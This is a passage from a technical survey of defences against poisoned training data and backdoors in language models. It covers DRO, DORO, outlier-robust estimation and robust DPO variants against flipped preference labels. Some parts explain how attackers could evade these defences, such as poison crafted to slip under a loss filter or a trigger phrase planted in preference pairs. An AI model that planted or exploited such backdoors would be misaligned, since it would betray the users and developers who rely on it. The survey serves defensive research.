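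Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result. It concerns poison made by flipping the labels of the group that the first model recognises most confidently. Let μ_c be the average probability that this model gives to the labels of an honest group, μ_p the same average for the poison, and σ the spread of both. The honest example has the lower loss with probability above 1 − ε if

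$$\sigma\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}}-1}\ \cdot\ \frac{\mu_c-\mu_p}{2}$$

With averages of 0.7 and 0.1 and a spread of up to 0.07, that probability is above 90 per cent. A method that gives more weight to the examples with the highest losses will then upweight the poisoned examples before the clean minority examples.

The result is narrower than its name suggests. It shows that the poison consistently has a higher loss than the honest group, so trimming the examples with the highest loss would remove the poison first, if the defender knew where to stop. It also covers flipped labels without a trigger, not the backdoors that models learn early.

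The experiments appear to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding, since the poison had a trigger and the first model still failed to learn it. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues argue that realistic attackers can add only a few examples, which are hard to learn. The amount of poison probably isn't the whole explanation, because one per cent of CelebA is about 1,600 images and anti-backdoor learning worked on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images. The first model in Just Train Twice is heavily regularised, which limits how closely it can fit unusual examples and may delay its learning of a trigger. Whether poison has a high or low loss therefore depends partly on how the defender trains the model and when they measure the loss.

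Some defences add information that the losses lack by comparing the training data with 10 to 1,000 examples known to be clean. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suspect that such a set will usually contain too few minority examples to protect those in the training data, but that a carefully balanced set might. In the toy case, the company would need trusted questions in Welsh as well as English, so that the defence did not treat an unusual language as evidence of poisoning.

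## Combining worst-case training with the removal of outliers

A defender may face both poisoned training examples and a different mix of inputs after deployment. The defender can make the ambiguity set large enough to cover both, or discard suspicious examples and take the worst case over the rest.

### A radius that covers the poison

Farokhi (2020), in *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, applied Wasserstein DRO directly to poisoned data, using Huber's contamination model: a share ε comes from the attacker's distribution H and the rest from the clean distribution P. With high probability, the trained model's average loss on P is no higher than the worst-case loss over the ambiguity set, provided the set's radius is

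$$\rho=r_n+\varepsilon\,W(H,P)$$

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, and r_n allows for the error in approximating a distribution with n examples drawn from it. The second term measures how much movement is needed to bring the poison back to where clean data would lie.

Both terms cause difficulty. With p > 2 variables, r_n shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/p) once n is large. One of Farokhi's data sets has 12 variables, so halving r_n would take 2^12, or 4,096, times as many examples. The second term depends on the share of poison and its distance from the clean data, and the defender knows neither. An attacker can also enlarge this term by placing the poison farther away. Farokhi assumes that extreme values are very rare, even in the poison, which keeps the distance finite, but the defender still does not know how large it is.

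### Turning the worst case into a penalty

Searching the whole ball is difficult, so Farokhi minimises an upper bound instead:

$$\max_{Q:\,W(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell]+\rho\,L(\theta)$$

L(θ) is the Lipschitz constant, the most the loss can change per unit of distance. The average loss can rise by at most ρL(θ) because the examples move by at most ρ on average. For logistic regression, L(θ) is at most a constant times the norm of the weights, so the defence is again a penalty on large weights. Labels can move as well as inputs, so this guarantee covers flipped labels, unlike the bound for adversarial training.

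Farokhi tested the penalty on three sets of tabular data, using half of each for training. In the label-flipping tests, the attacker changed wine-quality scores to 10, the maximum, or reversed the income labels in census records. In other tests, the attacker replaced the inputs of some wine and house-price records with random numbers. The penalised models predicted better than unpenalised ones when enough of the data was poisoned, but they did worse on the wine data when none of it was poisoned. None of these attacks was designed to defeat the penalty.

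The guarantee covers the average loss on clean data, so it does not rule out a backdoor, but the penalty can make a model less likely to learn one. Suppose adding "marble giraffe" to a question counts as a distance of 2 and raises a backdoored model's loss on the helpful answer from 0.2 to 3.0. L(θ) must then be at least 2.8 / 2 = 1.4, which adds at least 0.028 to the objective at a radius of 0.02. If learning the backdoor also lowers the loss on the poisoned 1 per cent of examples by 2.8, this reduces the average loss by 0.028, so the penalty at least cancels the benefit.

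That calculation assumes the loss would otherwise be flat, but L(θ) depends on the steepest change anywhere, and a useful assistant has to respond sharply to some small edits, such as adding "not" to "Please cancel my order". If such edits already put L(θ) above 1.4, learning the backdoor can leave the penalty unchanged.

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) penalises the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so every steep region near the training data adds to the penalty. For kernel regression, a simplified model of wide neural networks, Granziol proves that the penalty weakens a backdoor but also leaves the model less able to fit its data. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a stronger penalty reduced the attack success rate of a small L-shaped trigger and always reduced test accuracy. Randomly cropping and flipping the images helped against the backdoor only when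 combined with the penalty. The experiments did not include language models.

### Discarding the highest losses first

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) began with the problem that DRO often did worse than ordinary training on real data. They trained small networks on COMPAS, a set of records used to predict whether people will reoffend, and measured accuracy for groups defined by race and sex. The DRO models' accuracy jumped up and down during training even though their loss fell steadily.

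To test whether outliers were responsible, Zhai and colleagues trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses and repeated this five times. DRO became accurate and stable on the remaining 4,049 examples. They then flipped 20 per cent of the labels at random, which made ordinary training slightly worse and DRO much worse. The label flips are the clearer evidence, because the removal step may also have discarded difficult but valid examples.

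Their method, distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), combines the optimistic minimum of robust statistics with the pessimistic maximum of DRO:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{P'}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{P}(P')}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$$

P′ is what remains after removing a share ε of the training distribution, and 𝒫(P′) is the ambiguity set around it. In practice, the algorithm works on one batch at a time:

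1. Compute the loss on every example in the batch.
2. Discard the share ε with the highest losses.
3. Compute the worst-case loss over the remaining examples, for instance the average over the worst tenth (CVaR).
4. Update the parameters to lower that loss.

For the text experiment, Zhai and colleagues trained a BERT-base classifier on 269,038 online comments from CivilComments, each labelled as toxic or not. They measured accuracy on 16 groups, such as toxic comments that mention Muslims. The table also includes results for a ResNet-18 on CelebA faces. χ²-DRO uses the φ-divergence ball with φ(t) = (t − 1)²/2.

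| Method | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 53.9% | 92.0% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 82.8% | 66.4% | 89.1% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 92.9% | 72.2% | 90.5% | 68.0% |
| χ²-DRO | 83.9% | 67.8% | 90.1% | 65.6% |
| χ²-DRO with DORO | 82.2% | 68.3% | 90.1% | 67.2% |

The improvement on text is modest, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the worst group overlap. Zhai and colleagues also used group labels, which a defender may lack, to choose the best model from each training run. When they chose by average accuracy instead, CVaR with DORO scored only 45.4 per cent on the worst CelebA group, about the same as ordinary training at 45.8 per cent. They added no poison to either data set, so these results concern whatever errors the data already contained.

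### Why the discarded share has to exceed the poisoned share

Discarding exactly the right share of examples is not enough when the algorithm works in small batches. For the best CivilComments result, each batch had 128 comments and ε was 0.01, so DORO dropped one comment and averaged the loss over the worst tenth of the other 127.

Suppose 1 per cent of the training examples are poisoned and always have the highest losses. A random batch of 128 contains 1.28 of them on average, but about 37 per cent of batches contain two or more. In those batches, at least one poisoned example passes the filter and falls in the worst tenth, where it receives about ten times its ordinary weight. The table shows the total weight of the poisoned examples, averaged over batches, which would be 1 per cent in ordinary training.

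| Examples discarded from each batch of 128 | Poison's average weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 4.4% |
| 2 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.4% |

The defender therefore has to discard more than twice the poisoned share before the poison has less influence than under ordinary training. Discarding more data also removes more clean examples. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy peaked when DORO discarded 0.5 per cent of the data and fell when it discarded much more.

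An attacker who knew about DORO could try to craft poisoned examples with losses just below the cut-off, where they would escape the filter and gain the most weight. As with trimming, once the model has learned the trigger, the filter discards only clean examples.

### A case in which the filter keeps the outliers

Zhai and colleagues prove that the exact minimiser of the DORO objective has nearly the best possible CVaR on clean data, if the losses there are not too spread out. The weakest version of the result assumes only a finite root-mean-square loss σ, and the gap is then at most 4σ√ε/α, where α is the share of examples in the worst-case average. With σ = 1, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the bound is 4, which is too loose to be useful.

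The batch algorithm may not find that minimiser. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* shows how it can fail even at estimating an average, where the loss is the squared distance from the estimate to each data point. Setting α to 1 removes the worst-case step, so DORO drops the farthest points and averages the rest.

Suppose the clean points have 10,000 coordinates, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, so the true average is zero. Nearly all of these points lie about 100 units from the origin. The attacker replaces 10 per cent of the data with copies of a single point, which has 100 as its first coordinate and zero for the others. This point is also 100 units from the origin, so its distance does not distinguish it from the clean points.

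DORO starts from the average of the contaminated data, whose first coordinate is 10. The squared distance from this estimate is 90², or 8,100, for the outliers and about 10,100 for clean points, so the filter discards clean points and keeps every outlier. Outliers then make up a ninth of the remaining data, which moves the estimate to about 11, farther from the truth.

Modern robust estimators avoid this by measuring the outliers' combined effect on the variance. In the example, the outliers raise the variance along the first coordinate to about 900, compared with 1 along every other. A robust estimator finds the direction of greatest variance, reduces the weight of the points that lie farthest out in that direction, and repeats. Here the outliers are 90 units from the average and the clean points only about 10, so the outliers lose their weight first. The remaining error is proportional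 to √ε and does not grow with the number of coordinates.

### Treating contamination and shift separately

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* builds a training method on this estimator. The attacker may replace any ε fraction of the clean sample, and the deployed model may face any distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the clean one. The theorem covers linear models, such as logistic regression and SVMs, with convex losses that grow at a limited rate. It requires the clean inputs to have bounded covariance, which limits how much they vary in any direction, but assumes nothing about the labels.

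The method first turns the worst case into a penalty on the weights, as Farokhi does. Updating the weights then requires averages of the inputs, each multiplied by a number that changes during training, and the robust estimator supplies these averages. With enough data, the resulting model θ̂ satisfies

$$\max_{W(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\hat\theta)]\ \le\ \min_{\theta}\max_{W(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta)]+O\!\left(\sigma\zeta\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\|\theta^*\|\right)$$

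where σ² bounds the covariance, ζ is the loss's maximum rate of growth and θ* is the best model. The main advantage over Farokhi's guarantee is that ρ only has to cover the shift after training. The attacker cannot weaken the bound by moving the poison farther away.

In principle, the combination deals with both parts of a backdoor attack, the poisoned examples and the later appearance of the trigger. But if adding the trigger phrase counts as a distance of 2, the radius must be 2 to cover the case in which every question contains it. The penalty would then be a hundred times as large as at a radius of 0.02, and might leave the classifier unable to respond to much else.

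Some earlier methods put the contamination inside the ambiguity set. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee's outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO (2023) considers every distribution that the defender can reach by replacing a share ε of the training data and then moving the result by up to ρ. The set does contain the distribution the model will face, so the worst-case bound is valid. But *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* objects that the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows, and proves that when ρ is zero the objective becomes

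$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}(\ell)+\varepsilon\,\sup\ell$$

This removes the examples with the lowest losses and gives their weight to the worst possible example, which is the opposite of trimming. The same paper discusses a 2024 method by Wang, Shen, Zavlanos and Johansson, which uses a distance measure less sensitive to outliers and reduces their weight using prior knowledge. It did better than outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO in experiments on contaminated training data, but has no explicit bound on its error.

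Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, separate the two effects in that formula. The CVaR term comes from allowing an adversary to delete easy examples, and the supremum comes from allowing the adversary to add arbitrary ones. Their method assumes clean training data and protects against examples added after deployment. Because the supremum can be infinite, they restrict the added examples to a region that contains most of the training data. They point out that the defender cannot learn from the training data how much contamination will occur later, and so has to choose a level of protection by other means.

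On CivilComments, a version of this method that also uses group labels scored 51.6 per cent on the worst group, compared with 45.6 per cent for group DRO and 2.2 per cent for ordinary training. The classifier was linear and used counts of short word sequences. Chen and colleagues avoided fine-tuning a language model so that they could compare training objectives on the same inputs.

### Whether the assumptions hold for language models

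Neither Zhai and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested a backdoor, so their text results are not direct evidence about triggers. The theory is also of limited use, because some of its assumptions fit language models better than others.

A defender rarely knows how much of the training data is contaminated. The attacks on language models described in earlier sections used between 0.1 and 50 per cent poison. DORO's theory requires only an upper limit on the contaminated share, but a cautious limit means discarding clean data too. If the company in the toy case allowed for 5 per cent, DORO would discard about 500 examples in each pass, although only 100 are poisoned.

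Bounded covariance is more plausible, because many language models rescale their activations to a standard size, which limits how large their embeddings can be. DORO's assumption about losses is harder to satisfy, because a language model's loss has no upper limit. If the model gives a token a probability of 10^−20, the loss on that token is about 46, and a few such tokens in clean text can make σ, and therefore the bound, very large.

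Training the whole network violates the requirement for a linear model with a convex loss. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* leaves non-convex losses to future work. Farokhi's bound does not need convexity, but it needs a Lipschitz constant, which is hard to calculate for a large network, and it assumes that training finds the minimum.

A company could satisfy the requirement by leaving a language model unchanged and training only a linear classifier on its embeddings, for example to decide which requests to refuse. The theorem requires a number of examples roughly proportional to d/ε, where d is the length of an embedding. For BERT-base's 768-number embeddings and 1 per cent contamination, d/ε is 76,800 before constants and logarithmic factors, far more than the company's 10,000 examples.

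The embeddings would also have to come from a model that the attacker had not poisoned. The theorem assumes that the attacker can replace a share ε of the inputs and that the rest are sound. Fine-tuning the language model on poisoned data before computing the embeddings can change the embedding of every example, including the clean ones, and the robust estimator would then have no sound majority.

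## Poisoned preference data and robust preference optimisation

Researchers have applied DRO to language models most directly in preference training. A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻. An attacker can poison a pair by swapping the two answers, which leaves the text itself unchanged, so a text filter cannot detect the swap.

Several robust versions of preference training are called DRO. They differ in which parts of the data they treat as uncertain and in whether they give pairs with a high loss more or less weight.

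### How DPO learns from a pair

DPO compares the current model π_θ with a reference model π_ref, a fixed copy from before preference training. The margin m measures how far training has moved the model towards the better answer and away from the worse one:

$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]$$

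The loss on the pair is

$$\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$$

where σ is the logistic function. The constant β, often 0.1, controls how closely the model stays to the reference.

Suppose a customer asks how to reset a password, and the better answer gives instructions while the worse one refuses. The reference model gives each answer a log-probability of −40. After some steps, the model being trained gives the instructions −30 and the refusal −50. The margin is then 0.1 × (10 + 10) = 2, and the loss is 0.127, down from 0.693 at the start.

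If an attacker has swapped the answers, the same model has a margin of −2 on the pair and a loss of 2.127. Writing ∇m for the gradient of the original margin, the two gradients are

$$\text{correct pair: }-\sigma(-m)\,\nabla m=-0.119\,\nabla m\qquad\text{flipped pair: }+\sigma(m)\,\nabla m=+0.881\,\nabla m$$

Flipping the preference label adds exactly ∇m to the gradient, whatever the current margin m. The correctly labelled pair produces only a small gradient because the model has little left to learn from it, so the flipped pair's gradient is 7.4 times as large and points in the opposite direction.

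If the data contain many copies of this comparison and a share p of them are flipped, training converges to m = log((1 − p)/p), where the pushes from the correct and flipped copies cancel. This gives m = 2.20 with 10 per cent flipped and m = 0.41 with 40 per cent. The model keeps the right preference as long as fewer than half the copies are flipped. In real data the comparisons differ, so an attacker can concentrate the flips on one kind of request and outnumber the honest pairs there.

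### Reweighting whole pairs

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, proposed Dr. DPO, which treats the weights of the pairs as uncertain. Its loss over n pairs is

$$L=-\beta'\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}\right)$$

Differentiating this gives each pair a weight proportional to e^(−ℓ/β′), so pairs with a high loss count for less. Wu and colleagues describe the method as optimising against the worst case, but the formula favours distributions on which the loss is low. The method therefore minimises a minimum over distributions, as robust statistics does. Wu and colleagues also present the loss as an upper bound on the loss under an ideal distribution with correct rankings. It cannot be an upper bound for every nearby distribution, because on one correct and one flipped copy of the password pair it is 0.69, which is below the ordinary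 average of 1.13.

At the default β′ of 1, a pair's weight is proportional to σ(m), the probability the model assigns to the pair's label. The correct password pair then gets 88 per cent of the weight and its flipped copy 12 per cent. Their weighted gradients cancel exactly, so one flip offsets one correct comparison instead of about seven. With many copies, the margin keeps growing towards the more common label. This helps when flips are spread thinly, but it favours an attacker whose flipped pairs outnumber the correct ones for some kind of request.

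Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, wanted models to cope with users whose preferences differ from those in the training data. Their ambiguity sets cover the joint distribution of prompts, answers and labels. KLDPO trains on the distribution with the highest loss within a Kullback–Leibler divergence ball, which gives weights proportional to e^(ℓ/τ). These weights differ from Dr. DPO's only in the sign of the exponent, but with τ = 1 they give the flipped password pair 88 per cent of the total weight.

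WDPO, their Wasserstein version, in practice adds a penalty on how sharply the loss changes with the input. For a linear model on fixed text embeddings, the penalty on a pair is proportional to σ(−m)²‖θ − θ_ref‖². This pulls the parameters towards the reference. It also increases each pair's weight, proportionally most when the margin is near zero and the model is undecided.

In March 2025, Mandal and colleagues proposed a version based on total variation, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. If only the weights of existing pairs can change, then in the worst case, weight equal to the radius moves from the pairs with the lowest loss to the pair with the highest. With ten equally weighted pairs and a radius of 0.1, the highest-loss pair's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.2.

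Xu and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of models, the error in the estimated parameters shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. This rate describes sampling error, so collecting more pairs from a poisoned source brings the model closer to the solution for that poisoned source.

Wu and colleagues also interpret ordinary DPO as a form of DRO that treats the reference model's distribution of answers as uncertain. A smaller β corresponds to a larger radius, and quadrupling the radius halves the best β. In their experiments, a smaller β helped when low-quality answers had degraded the reference model, but it did not make up for swapped labels.

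### Treating only the label as uncertain

Kim, Verma, Tec and Tambe developed DPO-PRO in 2025 for a public-health application. It keeps the prompt and the answers fixed and treats only the preference between them as uncertain. With two possible labels, the worst case always moves probability towards the one with the higher loss, which is the label the model currently considers less likely.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, allow three things to vary. The mixture of groups in the data can change, which gives more weight to groups with a high loss. The prompt embeddings can move a short distance, as in adversarial training. Finally, a share ρ of each pair's label can flip, which adds a penalty on positive margins:

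$$\bar\ell(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})+\rho\,\max(m,0)$$

This loss is lowest at a margin of m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ) when ρ is below a half, which gives 2.20 for ρ = 0.1, whereas ordinary DPO keeps increasing the margin on a consistent pair without limit.

The penalty reduces the push from pairs whose labels already match the model's ranking and does not change the push from other pairs. With ρ = 0.1, the correct password pair's push falls from 0.119 to 0.019, while the flipped pair's stays at 0.881. High-loss pairs therefore gain relative weight. The table compares the four loss functions on copies of the password pair.

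| Loss | Correct pairs that one flip offsets at a margin of 2 | Final margin with 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.4 | 2.20 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 1 | No limit |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 55 | 1.10 |
| TPO's label penalty, ρ = 0.1 | 46 | 1.45 |

KLDPO and TPO make the model more cautious about every comparison, but they do not correct flipped labels. TPO's worst-case loss also gives no bound against these flips, because its limit ρ applies to each pair separately and undoing a flip means changing that pair's whole label, which requires ρ = 1. But once ρ reaches 0.5, the best margin is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

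### Tests with random and margin-based flips

Wu and colleagues swapped answers at random in Anthropic's data set of about 170,000 helpful and harmless dialogues, then trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the result. The table shows preference accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model ranks the better answer higher.

| Method | 0% flipped | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
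| DPO | 63.6% | 61.3% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 61.5% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 57.1% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 62.7% | 58.8% |

The conservative variant, cDPO, mixes the loss on the given label with the loss on the opposite one. For positive margins it is the same as TPO's label penalty, and here it made almost no difference. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan's rDPO assumes a flip rate ε and uses the loss

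$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If labels flip independently at that rate, its average equals the loss on clean labels.

Dr. DPO did best even with no added flips, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors already in the data. They also had GPT-4 compare Dr. DPO's answers with the data set's preferred answers. GPT-4 chose Dr. DPO's answers 56.7 per cent of the time with no added flips and 61.7 per cent with 40 per cent of labels flipped. More wrong labels should not improve a model, so small differences on this measure mean little.

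Jian and Yang tested poisoning on one model, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They gave it the first four tokens of social media posts, sampled eight continuations of each, and scored them for expressing fear and, to a lesser extent, anger. The highest- and lowest-scoring continuations became the preference pair. The attacker flipped the labels of 10, 20, 25, 30, 35 or 40 per cent of the training pairs, either at random or starting with those whose two scores differed most. All the test labels were correct.

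Only TPO's label penalty was active in these tests, so they say nothing about its other two parts. Jian and Yang plot the accuracies as curves and describe their order:

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Random flips | rDPO did best. TPO generally beat DPO and was competitive with Dr. DPO. |
| Margin-based flips, lower rates | Dr. DPO performed strongly. |
| Margin-based flips, higher rates | TPO did better than DPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO. |

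Every method lost accuracy as the attacker flipped more labels. Jian and Yang suggest that TPO did well at high flip rates because its penalty stops the model from becoming too confident about any pair, including the flipped ones. This is plausible because a model that has begun to fit a flipped pair has a positive margin on it, and the penalty then applies.

The tuning makes the results less informative for a defender. Jian and Yang chose each method's settings on validation pairs with correct labels, which a company with poisoned data may not have. They also tuned rDPO only over assumed flip rates of up to 20 per cent, so the rate it used was wrong in most of the tests.

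On the same benchmark with no poison, Dr. DPO scored 84.2 per cent with the Llama model, compared with 88.8 per cent for DPO. Wu and colleagues found the opposite on the dialogue data. A preference pair can have a high loss because its label is wrong or because the comparison is hard, and reducing the pair's weight helps only when the label is wrong.

### Removing the pairs with the most influence

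In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) consider an attacker who can swap the answers in any K of the N training pairs but cannot add pairs or change their text. The defender knows an upper limit on K but has no clean labels, and aims to train a model close to the one that ordinary DPO would have produced from the clean data.

Their analysis covers log-linear models, which score each answer by multiplying a fixed list of features ψ(x, y) by the parameters. For these models ∇m never changes during training, so the defender can calculate beforehand how much a flip of each pair would shift the gradient:

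$$s_i=\beta\,\|\psi(x_i,y_i^+)-\psi(x_i,y_i^-)\|$$

The attacker cannot hide a pair by swapping its answers, because the swap does not change this score. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores, whether or not they look suspicious. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives those K smaller weights, with the smallest weight going to the pair with the highest score.

Let δ be the highest score among the pairs that Trim-K keeps. For any attack on at most K pairs, the gradient differs from that of DPO on clean data by at most

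$$B+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}\qquad\text{with}\qquad B\le\frac{K\delta+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}$$

where s_(j) is the jth highest score. B is the bias from discarding pairs, and the other term covers flips among the pairs that remain. If training stays in a region where the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least μ, the final parameters differ from the clean ones by at most this total divided by μ.

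Suppose a company has 10,000 preference pairs and K is 100. The hundred highest scores average 1.5 and the next is 1.2. B is then at most 0.027 and the remaining term is 0.012, which gives a bound of 0.039. With no defence, flipping the hundred highest-scoring pairs could shift the gradient by at most 150/10,000, or 0.015. The bound calculated from the scores is never better than the one for ordinary DPO, because the limit on B already includes the undefended worst case. The actual bias may be far below its limit, so trimming can still help, but the bound does not guarantee it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds do not rank the methods.

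They tested the defences on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a data set built from Reddit. A frozen text encoder turned each answer into 384 numbers, so they did not fine-tune a language model. The attacker flipped the preference in 30 per cent of the pairs in one of three ways: at random, highest scores first, or with an algorithm that steers training towards a chosen model. That algorithm repeatedly picks the pair whose flip best matches the gradient change still needed.

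The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clean DPO model over 100 candidate answers per prompt, so zero is a perfect match. "Penalty" means an added quadratic penalty on distance from the reference parameters.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest scores | Steered flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
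| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Trim-K did best when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. Against the steered flips, it did worse than no defence because it discarded only 42 per cent of the flipped pairs. With the penalty added, it did better than no defence, but the penalty alone accounts for most of the improvement.

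rDPO had the true flip rate and was easily the best against random flips, yet it was the worst against the steered ones. With ε = 0.3, its loss keeps falling by about 0.75 for each further unit of margin. When flips are random, the honest pairs cancel this, but they cannot do so where the attacker has flipped most of the pairs that point in one direction. Dr. DPO failed for a similar reason, since it gives most weight to whichever side is already winning.

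WDPO and KLDPO came closest to the clean model under the steered attack, but their scores hardly varied between columns. A model that training left unchanged would also score the same in every column, so WDPO and KLDPO may be stable because they learned little from the labels, right or wrong.

The defences had less to correct when the attack was weaker. On samples of 6,000 pairs from three data sets, when the steering algorithm flipped 5 per cent of the labels, every method with the penalty ended up farther from the clean model than ordinary DPO did. When it flipped 20 or 30 per cent, the penalised methods ended up closer than DPO, though adding trimming to the penalty helped little.

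Choosing K is also difficult. In a test with 20 per cent of the labels flipped, Yang and colleagues selected K by comparing each result with the clean model, which a real defender could not do. Without the penalty, 16 of 18 selections were K = 0, which means no trimming or downweighting.

The guarantee does not extend to neural networks, where the effect of flipping a label changes with the parameters. Yang and colleagues tested a network with eight hidden units on the Reddit data, with 30 per cent of the labels flipped. The divergence was 0.213 for DPO, 0.141 with the penalty and 0.115 with both the penalty and Trim-K. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps lowered the last figure to 0.106. Trim-K without the penalty was again worse than DPO, at 0.297.

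### Random noise, chosen flips and triggers

The experiments cover two kinds of label error, random noise and targeted flips. Random noise affects every kind of request about equally, so correctly labelled pairs stay in the majority almost everywhere. In the targeted attacks (margin-based, highest-score and steered), the attacker chooses which labels to flip so as to do more damage.

| Method | What the defence allows to vary | Tests with random flips | Tests with targeted flips |
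|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | Weights of pairs | Language models of 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, linear model | Language model of 1 billion, linear model |
| WDPO and KLDPO | Prompts, answers and labels together | Linear model | Linear model |
| TPO | Group mixture, prompt embeddings, labels | Language model of 1 billion | Language model of 1 billion |
| Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K | Up to K labels | Linear model | Linear model, very small network |

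Yang and colleagues group DPO-PRO with methods for handling random noise or distribution shift. None of the experiments in the table included a trigger, and their evaluations used only ordinary prompts, so they could not have revealed a backdoor. Latent adversarial training has had some success against backdoors planted through preference data, but it was used to repair models that had already been trained.

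With a trigger, honest pairs no longer outnumber poisoned ones among the prompts that contain it. Suppose 100 of the company's 10,000 preference pairs have "marble giraffe" in the prompt and mark a refusal as the better answer, and no honest pair contains the phrase. Every margin is zero when training starts, so Dr. DPO and KLDPO both begin by weighting all pairs equally. If the honest pairs first make the model more likely to help, the loss on the poisoned pairs rises, and Dr. DPO lowers their weight while KLDPO raises it. Once the model learns to refuse when the phrase appears, the loss on those pairs falls and Dr. DPO restores their weight.

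At ρ = 0.1, TPO's penalty would limit the margin on the poisoned pairs to 2.20. With β = 0.1, that margin still multiplies the odds of the refusal against the helpful answer by e^22, or about 3.6 billion, relative to the reference model. A limit strict enough to stop the backdoor would also keep the model from learning most honest preferences.

Trim-K's threat model excludes an attacker who writes a trigger phrase into prompts, but an attacker could swap the answers on prompts that already contain a suitable phrase. The scores measure how much the two answers in a pair differ, and a trigger in the prompt does not necessarily make that difference unusual. If the attacker picked pairs with middling scores, all of those pairs would stay in the training data.

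## The computing cost of worst-case training

Most of the extra computation in worst-case training goes into searching for the worst case. The defender has to repeat this search at every update because the model has changed. Adjusting pixel values or activations takes fairly little computation, while trying out words or simulating a poisoner can take far more. DRO that only reweights examples doesn't need this search, but it has its own overhead.

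### The inner search

An ordinary training step has a forward pass, which computes the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients. Adversarial training adds K inner steps before each model update, and each inner step needs its own forward and backward pass. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, therefore estimate that it takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. *Fast is better than free* (2020) gives a similar figure of K times.

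Shafahi and colleagues measured the difference on image networks. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 780 minutes and adversarial training with seven inner steps took 5,418 minutes, 6.9 times as long. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training with two inner steps and 6.4 times as long with seven. These ratios are a little below K + 1, probably because an inner step needs gradients only for the input, not the parameters.

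Latent adversarial training can save more computation, because a search that starts at an inner layer can skip the layers below it. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that eight inner steps of the search take about two-thirds of the method's computation. The full method therefore takes about three times as much computation as the work outside the search, which includes a pass on clean text and one on perturbed text.

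They reduced the computation further by searching on a smaller copy of the model, with a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward blocks removed, and by training only a small correction to the activations. Together these changes cut the computation per step by 29.6 per cent on average, with a moderate loss of robustness. They tested only text classifiers, mainly against adversarial suffixes, which are strings added to the end of the input, and reported some results for strings added elsewhere.

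### Pretraining compared with fine-tuning

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, this gives

$$6\times(7\times10^{10})\times(1.5\times10^{13})=6.3\times10^{24}$$

Ten inner steps at every update would raise the total to

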